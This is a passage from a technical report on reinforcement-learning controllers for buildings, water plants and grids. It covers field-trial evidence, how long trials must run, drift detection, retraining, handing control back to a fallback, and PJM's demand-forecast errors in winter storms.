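A trial by ETH Zurich and its partners shows that many of these problems can occur together. In *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2024) used RL to cool a single 23 m² office in Dübendorf through cold-water pipes in the ceiling. The controller set the valve opening every five minutes to keep the room between 22 and 24°C during working hours.

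The rule-based controller ran from 24 to 29 June 2023, so the baseline covers at most five working days. One RL controller ran from 1 to 19 July. The building's operators then lowered the water temperature from 19 to 18°C, which raised the cooling power from about 600 to 750 watts. A retrained controller ran from 23 July to 21 August.

Compared with the rules, the first RL controller had 69% fewer temperature violations and used 9% less cooling. The second had 68% fewer violations but used more cooling, probably because colder water was available. The comfort improvement looks large enough to be real, but the energy results are much less certain. In simulation, RL had used 15% less energy than the same rules.

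The weather correction was also crude. Silvestri and colleagues multiplied each day's results by

(average outdoor temperature ÷ that day's) × (average sunshine ÷ that day's)

Suppose the averages are 25°C and normal sunshine, and one day has 20°C and half the sunshine. The factor is 1.25 × 2, or 2.5, so 300 watts of cooling becomes 750. Real cooling needs don't follow such a simple ratio. The result also depends on the temperature unit, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit give a temperature ratio of 1.13 instead of 1.25.

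The neighbouring room also affected the office. On 16 August, the occupants opened the door to that room, which was at about 22°C. The office temperature dropped sharply and the controller closed its valve. This was a sensible response, but the cool air had provided some of the cooling that the controller would otherwise have supplied.

### Better rules as a baseline

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran one test each of conventional control, improved rules and RL in a commercial building test facility. The improved rules came from Guideline 36, a set of standard control sequences published by ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers.

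According to *Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* (2024), average hourly energy use was 45% lower than the baseline with the improved rules and 66% lower with RL. The annual savings, estimated with a model calibrated to the building, were 42% with the improved rules and 54% with RL.

The choice of baseline matters more here than the choice of algorithm. In the annual estimate, better rules alone achieved more than three-quarters of RL's saving. RL used 21% less energy than those rules over the modelled year, compared with 38% less in the field tests. An operator who already has good rules should expect a saving closer to 21%, though that figure comes from a simulation. RL's saving against the original baseline also fell from 66% in the field tests to 54% in the annual estimate, which suggests that the test conditions favoured RL, although model error could explain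 some of the drop.

### A month in an Indiana house

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, report the confidence intervals that most field papers leave out. They tested MPC and RL for a month each in an occupied 1920s house in West Lafayette, Indiana. A heat pump with electric backup heated the house, and both controllers adjusted the thermostat each hour.

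MPC alternated with the ordinary thermostat, the baseline, during the winter of 2022–23. After the team removed incomplete days, 23 days of MPC and 65 of baseline remained. RL ran from 23 January to 23 February 2025 and also had 23 usable days, but the team compared it with the baseline from two winters earlier. Any change in the house or its occupants since then would affect the RL result but not the MPC one.

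To correct for weather, the team fitted a line for each controller:

daily energy = s × (9.78 − T)

where T is the average outdoor temperature in °C and s is the controller's energy use per degree. The values of s were 5.25 kWh for the ordinary thermostat, 4.29 for MPC and 4.14 for RL. On a day that averages 0°C, that means about 51, 42 and 41 kWh. The savings given earlier, 18.1% for MPC and 20.9% for RL, come from these lines and have 95% confidence intervals of 4.4 to 30.9% and 2.6 to 38.3%. Both controllers very probably saved energy, but the trial can't show which saved more.

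All three lines reach zero at the same temperature, so the percentage saving is the same in all weather by construction. This simplifies the estimate but hides any drop in the percentage saving during a cold snap.

The house was also cooler under the new controllers, averaging 19.1°C with MPC and 18.3°C with RL, compared with 19.9°C with the ordinary thermostat. The occupants' chosen temperatures averaged 19.5°C. When the team corrected for the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, the savings fell to 11.3% for MPC and 8.0% for RL. Well over half of RL's original saving seems to have come from a cooler house. MPC now had the higher estimate, though the difference was still not statistically significant.

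The occupants reported discomfort three times under RL, once on the second day and twice in mid-February. Both times in February, the house was at 18°C, which matched their stated preference for that time, so that preference may not have captured what they wanted. Practitioners usually accept up to 10% of people being dissatisfied. A standard comfort formula predicted that 7% would be dissatisfied with the ordinary thermostat, 10% with MPC and 14% with RL.

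The intervals rely on the standard assumptions of linear regression, including that errors are independent from one day to the next. If the house uses more energy than predicted on Monday, it may well do so on Tuesday too, perhaps because guests are staying. The real uncertainty would then be larger than the intervals show.

### How long a trial has to run

ASHRAE's Guideline 14 has an approximate formula that allows for this. As Gondian and Thiery present it, the uncertainty in a modelled baseline, as a fraction of the energy it predicts, is

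t × 1.26 × CV × √[(1 + ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ)] ÷ √n

where CV is the model's typical daily error as a fraction of average daily use, ρ is the correlation between one day's error and the next, n is the number of days in the trial, and t is 1 for 68% confidence or 1.96 for 95%. The 1.26 is a fixed factor in the approximation.

Suppose an operator has 365 days of baseline records, a model error of 8.6% and a correlation of 0.70. To measure a 10% saving to within half its size, the operator needs an uncertainty of at most 5% of baseline energy.

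1. The correlation term is √(1.7 ÷ 0.3), or 2.38.
2. At 68% confidence, the uncertainty is 1.26 × 0.086 × 2.38 ÷ √n, or 0.258 ÷ √n.
3. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives n = (0.258 ÷ 0.05)², or about 27 days.
4. At 95% confidence, 0.258 becomes 0.506, and n is about 103 days.

The fuller formula also accounts for the limited length of the baseline. With this correlation, 365 days contain about as much information as 64 independent days, but accounting for the baseline's length raises the 103 days only to 106.

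| Real saving | Days needed at 68% confidence | Days needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 107 | 409 |
| 10% | 27 | 103 |
| 20% | 7 | 26 |

Halving the saving quadruples the time needed to measure it, which matters when a building has only one electricity meter. If cooling is 40% of the building's electricity use, a 10% cooling saving is 4% of the metered total. With the same percentage error, measuring that 4% saving would take about 640 days at 95% confidence, so a separate meter for the cooling plant could be a good investment.

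Ignoring the correlation would reduce the 103 days to about 18 and could easily lead to overconfidence. Alternating the controllers daily makes the correlation helpful, because a busy week raises energy use under both. If nothing carried over from one day to the next, roughly ten days of strict alternation would give the same precision under these assumptions.

The formula is a rough guide, especially for very short trials. It was derived for linear models, but the industry also applies it to other kinds. Gondian and Thiery describe an earlier test on 537 commercial buildings in which the best method's 95% intervals contained the true annual energy use only 71% of the time. Some buildings may have changed between the two periods, which would make the method look worse than it is. In their own tests on simulated French homes, some methods still gave unreliable intervals. Treating 103 days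 as a minimum would be prudent.

### What one season can support

A 103-day trial that starts on 1 June ends on 11 September. The operator can then estimate that summer's energy savings fairly precisely, but the interval around that estimate covers only uncertainty about the days in the trial. It does not account for winter, when the learned controller may save more energy, save none or waste it.

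Advertising the result of a summer trial as "10% savings" can mislead readers about a building's annual savings, even if the figure is correct for the trial. Suppose a building uses 300 MWh in the cooling season and 700 MWh in the heating season, and a new controller cuts summer use by 10%, or 30 MWh. If the controller makes no difference in winter, the annual saving is 3%. If it uses 5% more energy than the old controller in winter, that adds 35 MWh, and the building's annual use rises by 5 MWh.

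Supporting separate claims about heating and cooling takes about 103 days of each. At that rate, a city with 12 days of extreme heat a year would need more than eight summers to support a claim about extreme heat. Errors in separate heat waves are less correlated, so fewer days might be enough, but one summer would still be far too short. For rare regimes, the operator has to rely mainly on simulation, tight limits and a good fallback.

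The alternating design has the same limitation. A ten-day trial in June could give a precise estimate of June's saving but no evidence about January's. Short alternating blocks spread across the year would better support an annual claim.

### What to measure besides energy

The Indiana house shows why trials should report comfort alongside savings. *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control* describes an RL controller that kept a test building comfortable in some cases but failed in others. A trial report should therefore give comfort by temperature band, results for the least comfortable room, and every complaint.

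Equipment wear takes years to appear, so a trial has to count the likely causes of wear, such as compressor starts and valve movements. If a learned controller saves $2,000 of electricity a year but shortens the life of a $60,000 compressor from 20 years to 12, the compressor's annual cost rises from $3,000 to $5,000, which cancels the saving. Learned control can also reduce wear. On one cold day in Indiana, the ordinary thermostat switched on the backup heater three times, while MPC and RL each switched it on once.

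Staff time belongs in the report too, but only 13 of the 104 papers in the Purdue-led review reported anything about costs or related difficulties. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up their system in another house would take nine engineer-days for MPC and six for RL. Even one engineer-day could cost more than $1,000, as much as several years of energy savings in a typical home.

Overrides and breakdowns should be counted separately because they can bias the energy result. If staff override the controller on the ten hottest days and the analysis drops those days, the reported saving covers only the days when the controller was doing well. The Swiss trial dropped days with at least 2.5 hours of lost connection, and the Indiana trial dropped days on which a controller ran for less than 20 hours. Both rules are reasonable for comparing algorithms, but an operator also pays for energy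 on the dropped days. Technical failures interrupted the Indiana RL controller five times, for about seven days in total. If the ordinary thermostat had run the house on those days, a 20.9% saving on the other 23 days would have averaged about 16% over the month.

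## Detecting drift, retraining and handing back control

A live trial measures savings only under the conditions at the time. Those conditions change when a chiller fouls, a tenant moves out or a river thaws early, and few operators can run a new trial after every change. They can monitor a few easily measured signals and decide in advance which ones should trigger retraining and which should return the plant to its old controller.

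### What each signal can reveal

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | Weather or demand with few or no training records | A plant that responds differently in familiar weather |
| Prediction error | Fouled equipment, new occupants, a faulty sensor | A wrong objective pursued with accurate predictions |
| Disagreement among models | Situations where the models are guessing | Errors that all the models share |
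| Broken limits | A written requirement that the plant no longer meets | Requirements that nobody wrote down |
| Operator overrides | An action that someone with wider knowledge rejected | Problems that staff have stopped looking for |
| Outcomes absent from the objective | Complaints, stale air, worn compressors, an empty reservoir | Outcomes that nobody measures |

If the score stays high but the objective no longer matches what the operators want, only overrides and outside outcomes can show the mismatch. In the shopping centre with clammy air, the first four signals could all have looked normal while the shopkeepers complained.

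Overrides need a recorded reason, because some only mean that the controller lacked information. RLCore, a company in Edmonton, Canada, sells a learned controller for waterworks. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* (2026), its chief executive gives the example of a football game that an operator knows will raise demand, but that the software has no information about. The software doesn't learn directly from overrides. This seems sensible, since an override made for a football game would be poor training data for chemical dosing, but it means that a person has to read the log.

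The override rate should also be calculated separately for each regime. Two overrides in 400 mild hours and nine in 60 humid hours give an unremarkable combined rate of 2.4%, even though the rate in humid weather is 15%.

### An alarm for small, lasting errors

Prediction error is the easiest signal to automate, and grid operators such as PJM already review their forecast errors. The difficulty is that a small lasting change looks like ordinary noise on any single day. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence:

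Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

Here zₜ is the day's error in standard deviations from its usual average. The allowance of 0.5 lowers the sum on ordinary days, and the alarm sounds when the sum exceeds the threshold of 5. A second sum uses −zₜ to detect errors in the other direction.

Suppose the error in predicting a cooling plant's daily energy use normally has a standard deviation of 40 kWh. A chiller then fouls and raises daily use by 40 kWh, or one standard deviation. The errors below are invented.

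| Day after the shift | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (z) | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Sum (S) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 5.1 |

No single day's error looks alarming, but the CUSUM sum passes its threshold of 5 on day 10, which is also the average delay for a shift of this size. If errors are independent and normally distributed, the two sums together raise a false alarm about every 465 days. An alarm triggered only when one day's error exceeds three standard deviations has a similar false-alarm rate but takes about 44 days to detect the same shift. Lowering the CUSUM threshold to 4 shortens the delay by only about two days and raises a false alarm every 168 days.

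A plant with ten such monitors would have a false alarm roughly every seven weeks, so it helps to monitor only the few quantities that matter. The ten-day detection delay is also longer than many heat waves, so the CUSUM suits slow problems such as fouling, and the plant still needs immediate alarms on temperatures and pressures.

#### Errors that come in spells

As in a live trial, daily errors are rarely independent, and a humid week can produce a run of them in the same direction. Such a week could include six days at z = 1.5, which would raise the sum from 0 to 6. If the errors were independent, the chance that six given days would all reach 1.5 would be only about one in 11 million.

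By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.3 between one day's error and the next would cut the gap between false alarms from 465 days to two or three months. At 0.7, the correlation used earlier to calculate trial length, false alarms would come about once a month, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

One remedy is to subtract the part of today's error that can be predicted from yesterday's error, and run the CUSUM on the rest. This restores the false-alarm rate, but it also removes much of the shift. With a correlation of 0.7, a lasting shift of one standard deviation shrinks to 0.42, and detecting it takes about 50 days. Comparing the plant with a similar one nearby is better where possible, because the humid week affects both plants but the fouled chiller affects only one. In either case, the operator should run the method on a few years of records and count the alarms before choosing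 a threshold.

The standard deviation also changes with the season, so each season needs its own estimate. Raisch, Langtry and colleagues (2025) found in *Adapting to Change* that models of simulated Central European houses predicted indoor temperature much better in winter than in summer. Heating holds rooms near their setpoint in winter, while the weather drives the temperature in summer. If the summer standard deviation were twice the winter one, an alarm set up in winter would sound falsely about every two weeks in summer, even if the errors were independent.

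### Recalibration or a real change?

A drift alarm doesn't identify the cause. Wibowo and colleagues say that identifying an unknown source of change from the data alone is a problem for future research, so operators need other evidence to find it.

Suppose the thermometers on a chiller read 7°C for the water leaving it and 12°C for the water returning, with a flow of 20 kg a second. The plant's software calculates the cooling as 20 × 4.19 × 5, or 419 kW. A technician then corrects the thermometer on the supply pipe, and it now reads 8°C for the same water. The calculated cooling falls 20% to 335 kW, although the chiller hasn't changed.

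Three checks would distinguish this from a real loss of cooling. The maintenance log should show work on the sensor at the time of the jump. A second thermometer on the same water should show no jump. And if the chiller had lost a fifth of its cooling, the return water or the rooms would soon have warmed. Sensor drift, which also affected the chiller trials, is harder to recognize because the readings change gradually, so someone has to check the sensor against a separate instrument from time to time.

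The right response to drift depends on whether a thermometer was recalibrated or the plant itself changed. After a recalibration, engineers should correct the older readings to match the new scale, or the training data will mix two scales. If the plant changed, the old readings are accurate but describe how it behaved before the change.

These problems are acute in drinking-water plants. In *GVFs in the Real World*, Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023) studied a Canadian plant that records 480 sensor values every second. Noisy readings settle after operators clean the sensors by hand. The plant also regularly runs water backward through its filters to clean them, which changes the range of valid readings. An alarm that ignores the operating mode would therefore sound during routine cleaning.

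A real seasonal change usually affects several readings at once. Snowmelt, for example, raises a river's flow, turbidity (cloudiness) and organic matter. If turbidity alone jumps on a dry January afternoon, the sensor is the first thing to check.

### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

If a real change caused the drift, the policy has to change too. Researchers disagree about whether to keep it fixed between scheduled tests and replace it when necessary, or to let it keep learning while it runs.

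The main advantage of freezing a policy is that its test results stay valid. If engineers test it in October on the previous winter's records, the same policy is still running in January, and they can reproduce any failure. A policy that changes every night may no longer match the version that passed the tests.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue for continual learning wherever a system still receives a trustworthy reward after deployment and the world is too complex for any finite training to cover. They say such a world keeps changing for four reasons: the controller's own actions alter it, conditions shift, people's goals evolve, and situations arise that training never included. A frozen policy then gets worse until someone notices and retrains it. In response to the safety argument against continual learning, they say that a decaying policy isn't safe either, and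 that relying on people to intervene carries its own risks.

Their commercial examples are a code-completion tool and the ride-hailing company Lyft. The code tool's retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. Lyft's system earned over $30 million a year in extra revenue. Lyft's team wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and tested it extensively before the full launch. Errors are more serious in water treatment, because a bad chemical dose can end up in the town's water, while a programmer can dismiss a bad suggestion with a keystroke.

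The case for continual learning is strongest for changes in weather and equipment. It is much weaker for changes in what operators want, because a learner trained on an outdated reward will get better at the wrong thing. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to rewards that operators can trust, and acknowledge that a degrading sensor can corrupt the learning signal. They also recommend continual monitoring and a fallback policy.

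Continual learning can interfere with drift monitoring. If a thermometer drifts slowly, the model adapts to it, the prediction error stays small and the CUSUM alarm never triggers. Operators can avoid this by keeping a frozen copy of the model in shadow operation and running the alarm on the copy's errors.

#### Evidence from simulated houses

Raisch and colleagues compared ways of updating a neural network that predicts indoor temperature over the next hour. They started with a general model trained on 450 simulated houses and tuned it to each of eight others. Continual learning starts each update from the latest version for that house, while transfer learning starts again from the general model. The table gives the average error in °C with monthly updates, in houses where neither the building nor the occupants changed.

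| Method | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned once, then frozen | 0.110 | 0.105 | 0.110 |
| Continual: newest month only | 0.093 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Continual: newest month plus last year's same season | 0.091 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| Transfer: all data so far | 0.090 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| No general model: all data so far | 0.575 | 0.117 | 0.103 |

The frozen model hardly got worse in five years. It fell behind because the others improved, mostly in the first three years. It had been trained on only one month of data from each house, so a model frozen after a full year might have done much better.

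The best continual and transfer methods were practically tied, each about 28% better than the frozen model over the five years. The choice of data for each update mattered more than the choice between them. Transfer learning took more computing as the records grew, while the amount of computing the seasonal method used levelled off after the first year.

The team then simulated 40 houses over seven years, with random renovations and changes of occupants, and updated the models every two months. The average error was 0.163°C for the frozen model and 0.106°C for the seasonal method, a reduction of 35%, or about 0.06°C. The study didn't test whether this reduction would change what a controller does.

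Renovation caused problems for every method. In a separate test, all eight houses got new insulation on the same day, and models that kept training on all the old records recovered slowly. Discarding the records from before the renovation helped, particularly in winter. An operator can do this easily because the renovation date is known.

These results are good evidence for regular updates, but they don't settle the dispute. A model updated once a month is frozen between updates, and an engineer could test each version before deploying it.

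### Forgetting last winter

Updating a model on new data can damage what it learned from old data, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A neural network uses many of the same weights in every season, so adjusting them to fit July can worsen its predictions for January, and operators may not notice until cold weather returns.

The seasonal method in the table counters this by replaying old records. After October 2026, for example, it would train the model on that month plus September, October and November 2025, so the training data would include a November just before the next one began. By year 5, this model's error was 15% lower than that of the model updated only on the newest month.

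Another method, elastic weight consolidation, protects the weights that mattered most for earlier data. In its usual form, training minimizes

error on new data + λ × the sum of Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value before the update, Fᵢ estimates how important it was, and λ sets the strength of the protection. It beat the frozen model by 23%, a little less than replaying last year's season.

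Forgetting matters more for controllers than Raisch and colleagues suggest it does for buildings. They don't consider it a major concern there, because a model only has to perform well on current conditions. But their tests always used the month after each update, when the weather has usually changed only gradually, so the results give little evidence of how a model would handle a sudden cold snap in October. An operator can test for forgetting by setting aside data from the coldest weeks of last winter and rejecting any update that does noticeably worse on them than the previous version.

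Many simulations of learned control would not reveal the problem. Ruiz de Vargas, Raisch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counter-Dyna* that earlier studies let controllers train on an episode from April and then on one from February, which is impossible in a real building. They trained their controller in strict date order. It needed five weeks of building data, compared with 6 to 12 months in earlier work, and showed potential cost savings of 5.3 to 17.0% in simulation. Learning this quickly is useful, but five weeks of data still come from one season.

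### A drinking-water plant in Alberta

In University of Alberta research at the water plant in Drayton Valley, Janjua and colleagues used real sensor data to train a network for each sensor. The network predicts the value function from the start of the report, with the sensor's readings in place of the rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the prediction covers about the next 100 steps.

The program doesn't have to wait 100 steps to learn. After each new reading o, it calculates

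δ = o + γv′ − v

where v is its previous prediction and v′ is its new one, then adjusts the network to make δ smaller.

A frozen network predicted well when it was trained on four days of records and tested on the fifth. A longer test used 1 to 23 November for training, the last week of November for choosing settings, and 1 to 7 December for testing. In that test, the predictions of both the frozen network and a version that kept learning started far from the correct values for water temperature and filter pressure. Only the version that kept learning closed the gap.

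This shows that a frozen predictor can go out of date within about a week at a river-fed plant. But the test replayed old logs, covered two sensors and didn't involve controlling the plant. The frozen network was never updated, so the result doesn't show that learning every ten seconds beats retraining every night.

Seasonal change also causes problems for continual learning. The learning rate sets how far each new reading moves the network. If it is too low, the model adapts too slowly, and if it is too high, the model fits noise. In a follow-up study, *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a pretrained predictor on records from one week, one month and three months after the training period. Very low rates worked well after a week but less well as the gap grew.

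The team tried to choose the rate in advance with a model that finds similar moments in the old records and replays what followed. This worked reasonably well with one week of data, but the model could not reproduce the change to a particular later month. Even starting it from moments that resembled that month, which an operator couldn't know beforehand, made little difference.

The work has since moved from prediction to control. Hemmadi (2025), in *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world*, reports that software from RLCore, founded by two of the university's researchers, adjusts the plant's chemical doses and how often it washes the filters, within ranges that plant operators set. Amii, the Alberta research institute where both founders are fellows, says on its page *From Research to Reality* that the company's technology is active in three water and wastewater plants.

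RLCore's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* reports that chemical costs fell by 13% and the plant's average response time fell from 12 hours to one. A faster response helps when river water changes within a day. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley’s Water Operations* reports that the pilot also indicated that 15% less water was wasted in washing the filters.

The evidence on filter condition is harder to interpret. RLCore's *Drayton Valley Backwash Agent* compares one set of filters with a baseline set over ten months of 2025. The agent's filters started less permeable than the baseline filters and ended more permeable. But according to the chart's caption, an agent was also active on the baseline filters until September, so the baseline wasn't conventional control for most of that time.

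None of these accounts gives results by season or compares the learning controller with a frozen copy of itself. They show that a learned controller can run at a working water plant, but not how much continued learning contributes to the savings.

For most plants, a reasonable compromise is to let a candidate model learn continuously in shadow and have a person approve each version before it takes control. Learning in live operation makes more sense when conditions change faster than people can approve updates and every action in the permitted range is safe. The Drayton Valley arrangement may meet this test if its operators choose the ranges well.

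### Handing back control

Some problems can't wait for a new version, so the plant needs a fallback, usually the old rule-based controller. These triggers would suit a cooling plant.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A temperature nears its safe limit, readings stop arriving, or an operator asks | Fallback at once |
| The plant enters conditions with no training records, or the models disagree for several hours | Advice only, or fallback |
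| The CUSUM alarm sounds | An engineer looks for the cause within a day or two; narrower limits until then |
| Staff override the controller repeatedly for the same reason, or complaints rise | Fallback in that regime until someone has revised the objective |

Excessive setpoint movement should also have a trigger. *Understanding the potential for reinforcement learning based WRRF control optimization* describes a learned controller in a simulated wastewater plant that met the discharge limits but tended to alternate between very low and very high oxygen setpoints. This would have caused excess wear on real equipment.

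A trigger has to leave the fallback enough time to work. Suppose a server room warms by 0.2°C a minute when cooling falls short, and the fallback needs ten minutes to take full effect. The room will warm by another 2°C after the handover, so the trigger must be set at 25°C or below to stay within a 27°C limit. In a reservoir, no fallback can recover water that the policy has already released, so the trigger should be based on planned releases and act before the lake is low.

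#### A smooth handover

Switching controllers can itself cause a jolt. PID controllers often leave out the rate-of-change term and set a valve to

u = K × e + I

where e is the current temperature error, K is its gain and I is the accumulated term. If the controller sits idle for a week while I keeps accumulating, it may demand a valve opening of 80% the moment it takes over from a learned controller that had the valve at 35%.

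The standard remedy is to calculate I at handover so that the new output equals the old one. If the valve is at 35%, the room is 1°C too warm and K is 10 percentage points per degree, I should be 35 − 10, or 25. The valve then starts at 35% and moves gradually from there. Ramping a setpoint also prevents a jolt, though an emergency handover may have to skip the ramp and cause one.

#### A delay before switching back

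Without a delay before the learned controller resumes control, the plant can switch repeatedly between controllers. Suppose the learned controller takes 20 minutes to push a room past its temperature trigger and the fallback takes 20 minutes to cool it again. If control returns as soon as the temperature recovers, the plant will switch 72 times a day, possibly starting and stopping chillers each time.

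The switch away from learned control should therefore be quick, and only the return should be delayed. Before switching back, the operator might require the temperature to stay at least one degree below the trigger for 24 hours and a person to confirm that the cause has gone. After three withdrawals in a month, the learned controller could stay off until an engineer has explained all three.

#### Practice

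A fallback that nobody uses tends to become unreliable. Its settings may predate a renovation, and the people who understood it may have left. Running it for one day every two weeks keeps it working and gives staff practice. If the learned controller saves 10%, this reduces the saving by about 0.7 percentage points. Those days also supply fresh baseline data in every season, which continues the live trial on a small scale.

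Each shift, including the night shift, should also practise an unplanned takeover and record how long it takes. If the server room described above needs a handover within ten minutes and the night shift takes 25, the trigger has to be automatic or come much earlier.

### The review before each season

The review should start about six weeks before the season, to leave time for retraining, testing and a period in shadow mode. A river-fed waterworks would hold its review before the spring thaw, and a reservoir operator before the flood season. This sample review is for a building about to enter winter.

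1. Ask operators and occupants what they want this winter that they didn't want last winter. Read last winter's overrides and complaints, then update the objective and limits.
2. List every change to the building, equipment and occupants since last winter, with dates. Mark older records that no longer describe the plant.
3. Check the important sensors against a separate instrument, and correct the old readings where necessary.
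4. Add last winter's records to the coverage table. Assign the fallback or advisory operation to any cell with too few.
5. Replay the coldest weeks on record, plus an invented colder one, with both the learned controller and the old one. Look at the coldest room as well as the average.
6. Run the current version and last winter's version on the same cold weeks. If the current one does worse, restore the older version or retrain with winter data.
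7. Reset the alarms to winter's standard deviations, and count how many false alarms they would have raised last winter.
8. Update the fallback's settings and run it for a full day. Test one smooth handover and one emergency handover.
9. Have every shift take control by hand, and fix whatever slowed them down.
10. Write down how much authority the controller will have, who approved it and what would withdraw it. Start with narrow limits, and set a date to review them after the first two weeks of real cold.

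## When learned load forecasts met unfamiliar demand

Few learned controllers have a published record in extreme weather, but grid operators have relied on learned demand forecasts for years and review the errors after major storms. These forecasts matter to control because some power stations can't start on demand. *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026) notes that some stations serving the eastern United States take 48 hours to start, and others must run for at least 96 hours once started. Grid operators therefore have to decide which stations to start before they know how much electricity people will use. There may not be enough stations running if the forecast is too low, and customers pay for stations they didn't need if it is too high.

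### How PJM forecasts demand

PJM, the largest US grid operator, covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. Every day it runs a market in which buyers bid for the electricity they expect to need the next day. It then starts extra power plants if the market hasn't secured enough generation to cover PJM's own demand forecast plus a reserve.

PJM (2023) describes the hourly forecast as one of its first uses of machine learning. Several neural networks predict load (total demand) from past load, weather, the day of the week and holidays. Two are designed for sudden weather changes. Other programs search for past days with similar weather and use the load on those days as a guide. PJM blends the results, updates the forecast every hour and lets its dispatchers adjust it.

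The weather inputs are forecasts too. PJM buys them from three companies and gives more weight to whichever has been most accurate. An error of one degree Fahrenheit can change the load forecast by about 2,600 MW on a hot day, but by much less in mild weather.

Staff give holiday forecasts extra attention because closed schools and businesses make the models less accurate. At least two days ahead, they calculate a correction from the weather and the models' errors on the same holiday in previous years. This works best if the holiday has similar weather each year.

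### Elliott: a cold Christmas outside the training data

Winter Storm Elliott reached PJM's region on 23 December 2022. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) gives these peaks, with emergency demand reductions added back to the actual load.

| Day | Forecast peak | Actual peak | Shortfall in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December | 126,968 MW | 136,010 MW | 9,042 MW (6.6% of actual) |
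| 24 December | 121,723 MW | 131,113 MW | 9,390 MW (7.2% of actual) |

Elsewhere the report gives about 136,000 MW for the evening of 24 December, which would make the second error larger. Even on the lower figure, both errors were more than twice the 3% that many grid operators aim for.

The models had trained on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, which included no weather as cold. The temperature also fell unusually fast. In some areas it dropped 29°F in 12 hours, compared with a previous PJM record of 22°F in 2014, according to S&P Global (2023).

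Christmas Eve also fell on a Saturday for the first time since 2016. The lowest load that night was higher than the peak on the same date in any of the previous ten years. The three years of data contained no day like this, so holding out whole seasons for testing wouldn't have provided one.

Staff adjustments reduced the forecast error for 23 December but increased it for 24 December. On 22 December, staff raised the next day's forecast peak from 124,600 MW to about 127,000 MW, which removed about a fifth of the error. Early on 23 December, load was below the forecast, and the team concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would do so again the next day. But the cold front was still crossing the region, and load climbed all day. The final forecast for 24 December was about 2,300 MW below the preliminary one, which made the error about a third larger. An automatic correction based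 on the latest errors could easily have made the same mistake.

PJM's holiday forecasts had been too high more often than too low, so in recent years the team had changed its process to lower them. That change may have contributed too, but PJM doesn't report how many megawatts it took off the Elliott forecasts.

Other grid operators had similar trouble. *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets grid reliability standards (NERC), found that most of the worst-affected operators significantly underestimated their peaks. The forecast by MISO, which operates in the central United States, was 5.5% too low. New England's peak forecast was accurate, perhaps because fewer homes there use electric heating and the cold was less unusual.

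### How much of the emergency came from the forecast

At the start of 23 December, PJM expected to have about 158,000 MW of capacity available. Generator outages then rose from about 13,400 MW early that morning to 36,100 MW by 22:00. Generator owners gave less than an hour's notice, or none, for 92% of the forced outages during the storm.

A rough calculation separates the two problems. It leaves out exports and emergency measures, and treats the increase in outages as capacity PJM had counted on.

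| Capacity left at the evening peak | Outages stay at the morning level | Outages rise by 22,600 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Load matches the forecast | 31,000 MW | 8,400 MW |
| Load reaches its actual peak | 22,000 MW | −600 MW |

The outages were the larger problem. The forecast error alone would have left plenty of capacity, but it was big enough to use up what remained after the outages. PJM responded by cutting exports, running stations above their normal limits, borrowing reserves from neighbours and calling on customers who had agreed to use less. PJM didn't have to cut anyone off, even though those customers provided only about 1,100 of the 4,336 MW it expected from them that evening.

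PJM did not start about 3,000 MW of slow-starting power stations early enough for the evening peak because it expected a large surplus. A correct load forecast would still have shown a surplus of about 22,000 MW, so it might not have changed the plan.

PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Recommendations* (2024) lists the changes PJM made after the storm. PJM reviewed its forecasting staff, extended its weather forecasts from 7 to 15 days and wrote procedures for adjusting to the risk of forecast error in extreme weather. It also began running its long-term planning model, which uses a longer history of data, alongside its operational models. Separately, it changed the conditions that trigger extra reserves, which protect against generator failures as well as bad forecasts.

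### Fern: the error in the other direction

Winter Storm Fern brought snow and ice to PJM's region from 23 to 26 January 2026, followed by days of severe cold. On 22 January, PJM forecast a peak of 147,347 MW for the morning of 27 January, which would have broken its winter record of about 144,000 MW. Load during the event peaked at 140,049 MW on 29 January.

Demand was unusually high even though it fell short of the forecast. Romero Luna, who works for PJM's independent market monitor, calculates that average load from 24 January to 2 February was 5.6% higher than in any other ten-day period in PJM's history.

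*System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) lists the four January days on which PJM's evening forecast for the next day missed the peak by more than 3%.

| Date | Forecast | Average hourly error | Error at the peak | PJM's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Too low | 1.74% | 3.56% | Colder than forecast |
| 20 January | Too high | 2.01% | 4.07% | Lower demand than expected after a holiday |
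| 27 January | Too high | 4.59% | 7.65% | Much warmer than forecast |
| 28 January | Too high | 4.24% | 5.41% | Much warmer than forecast |

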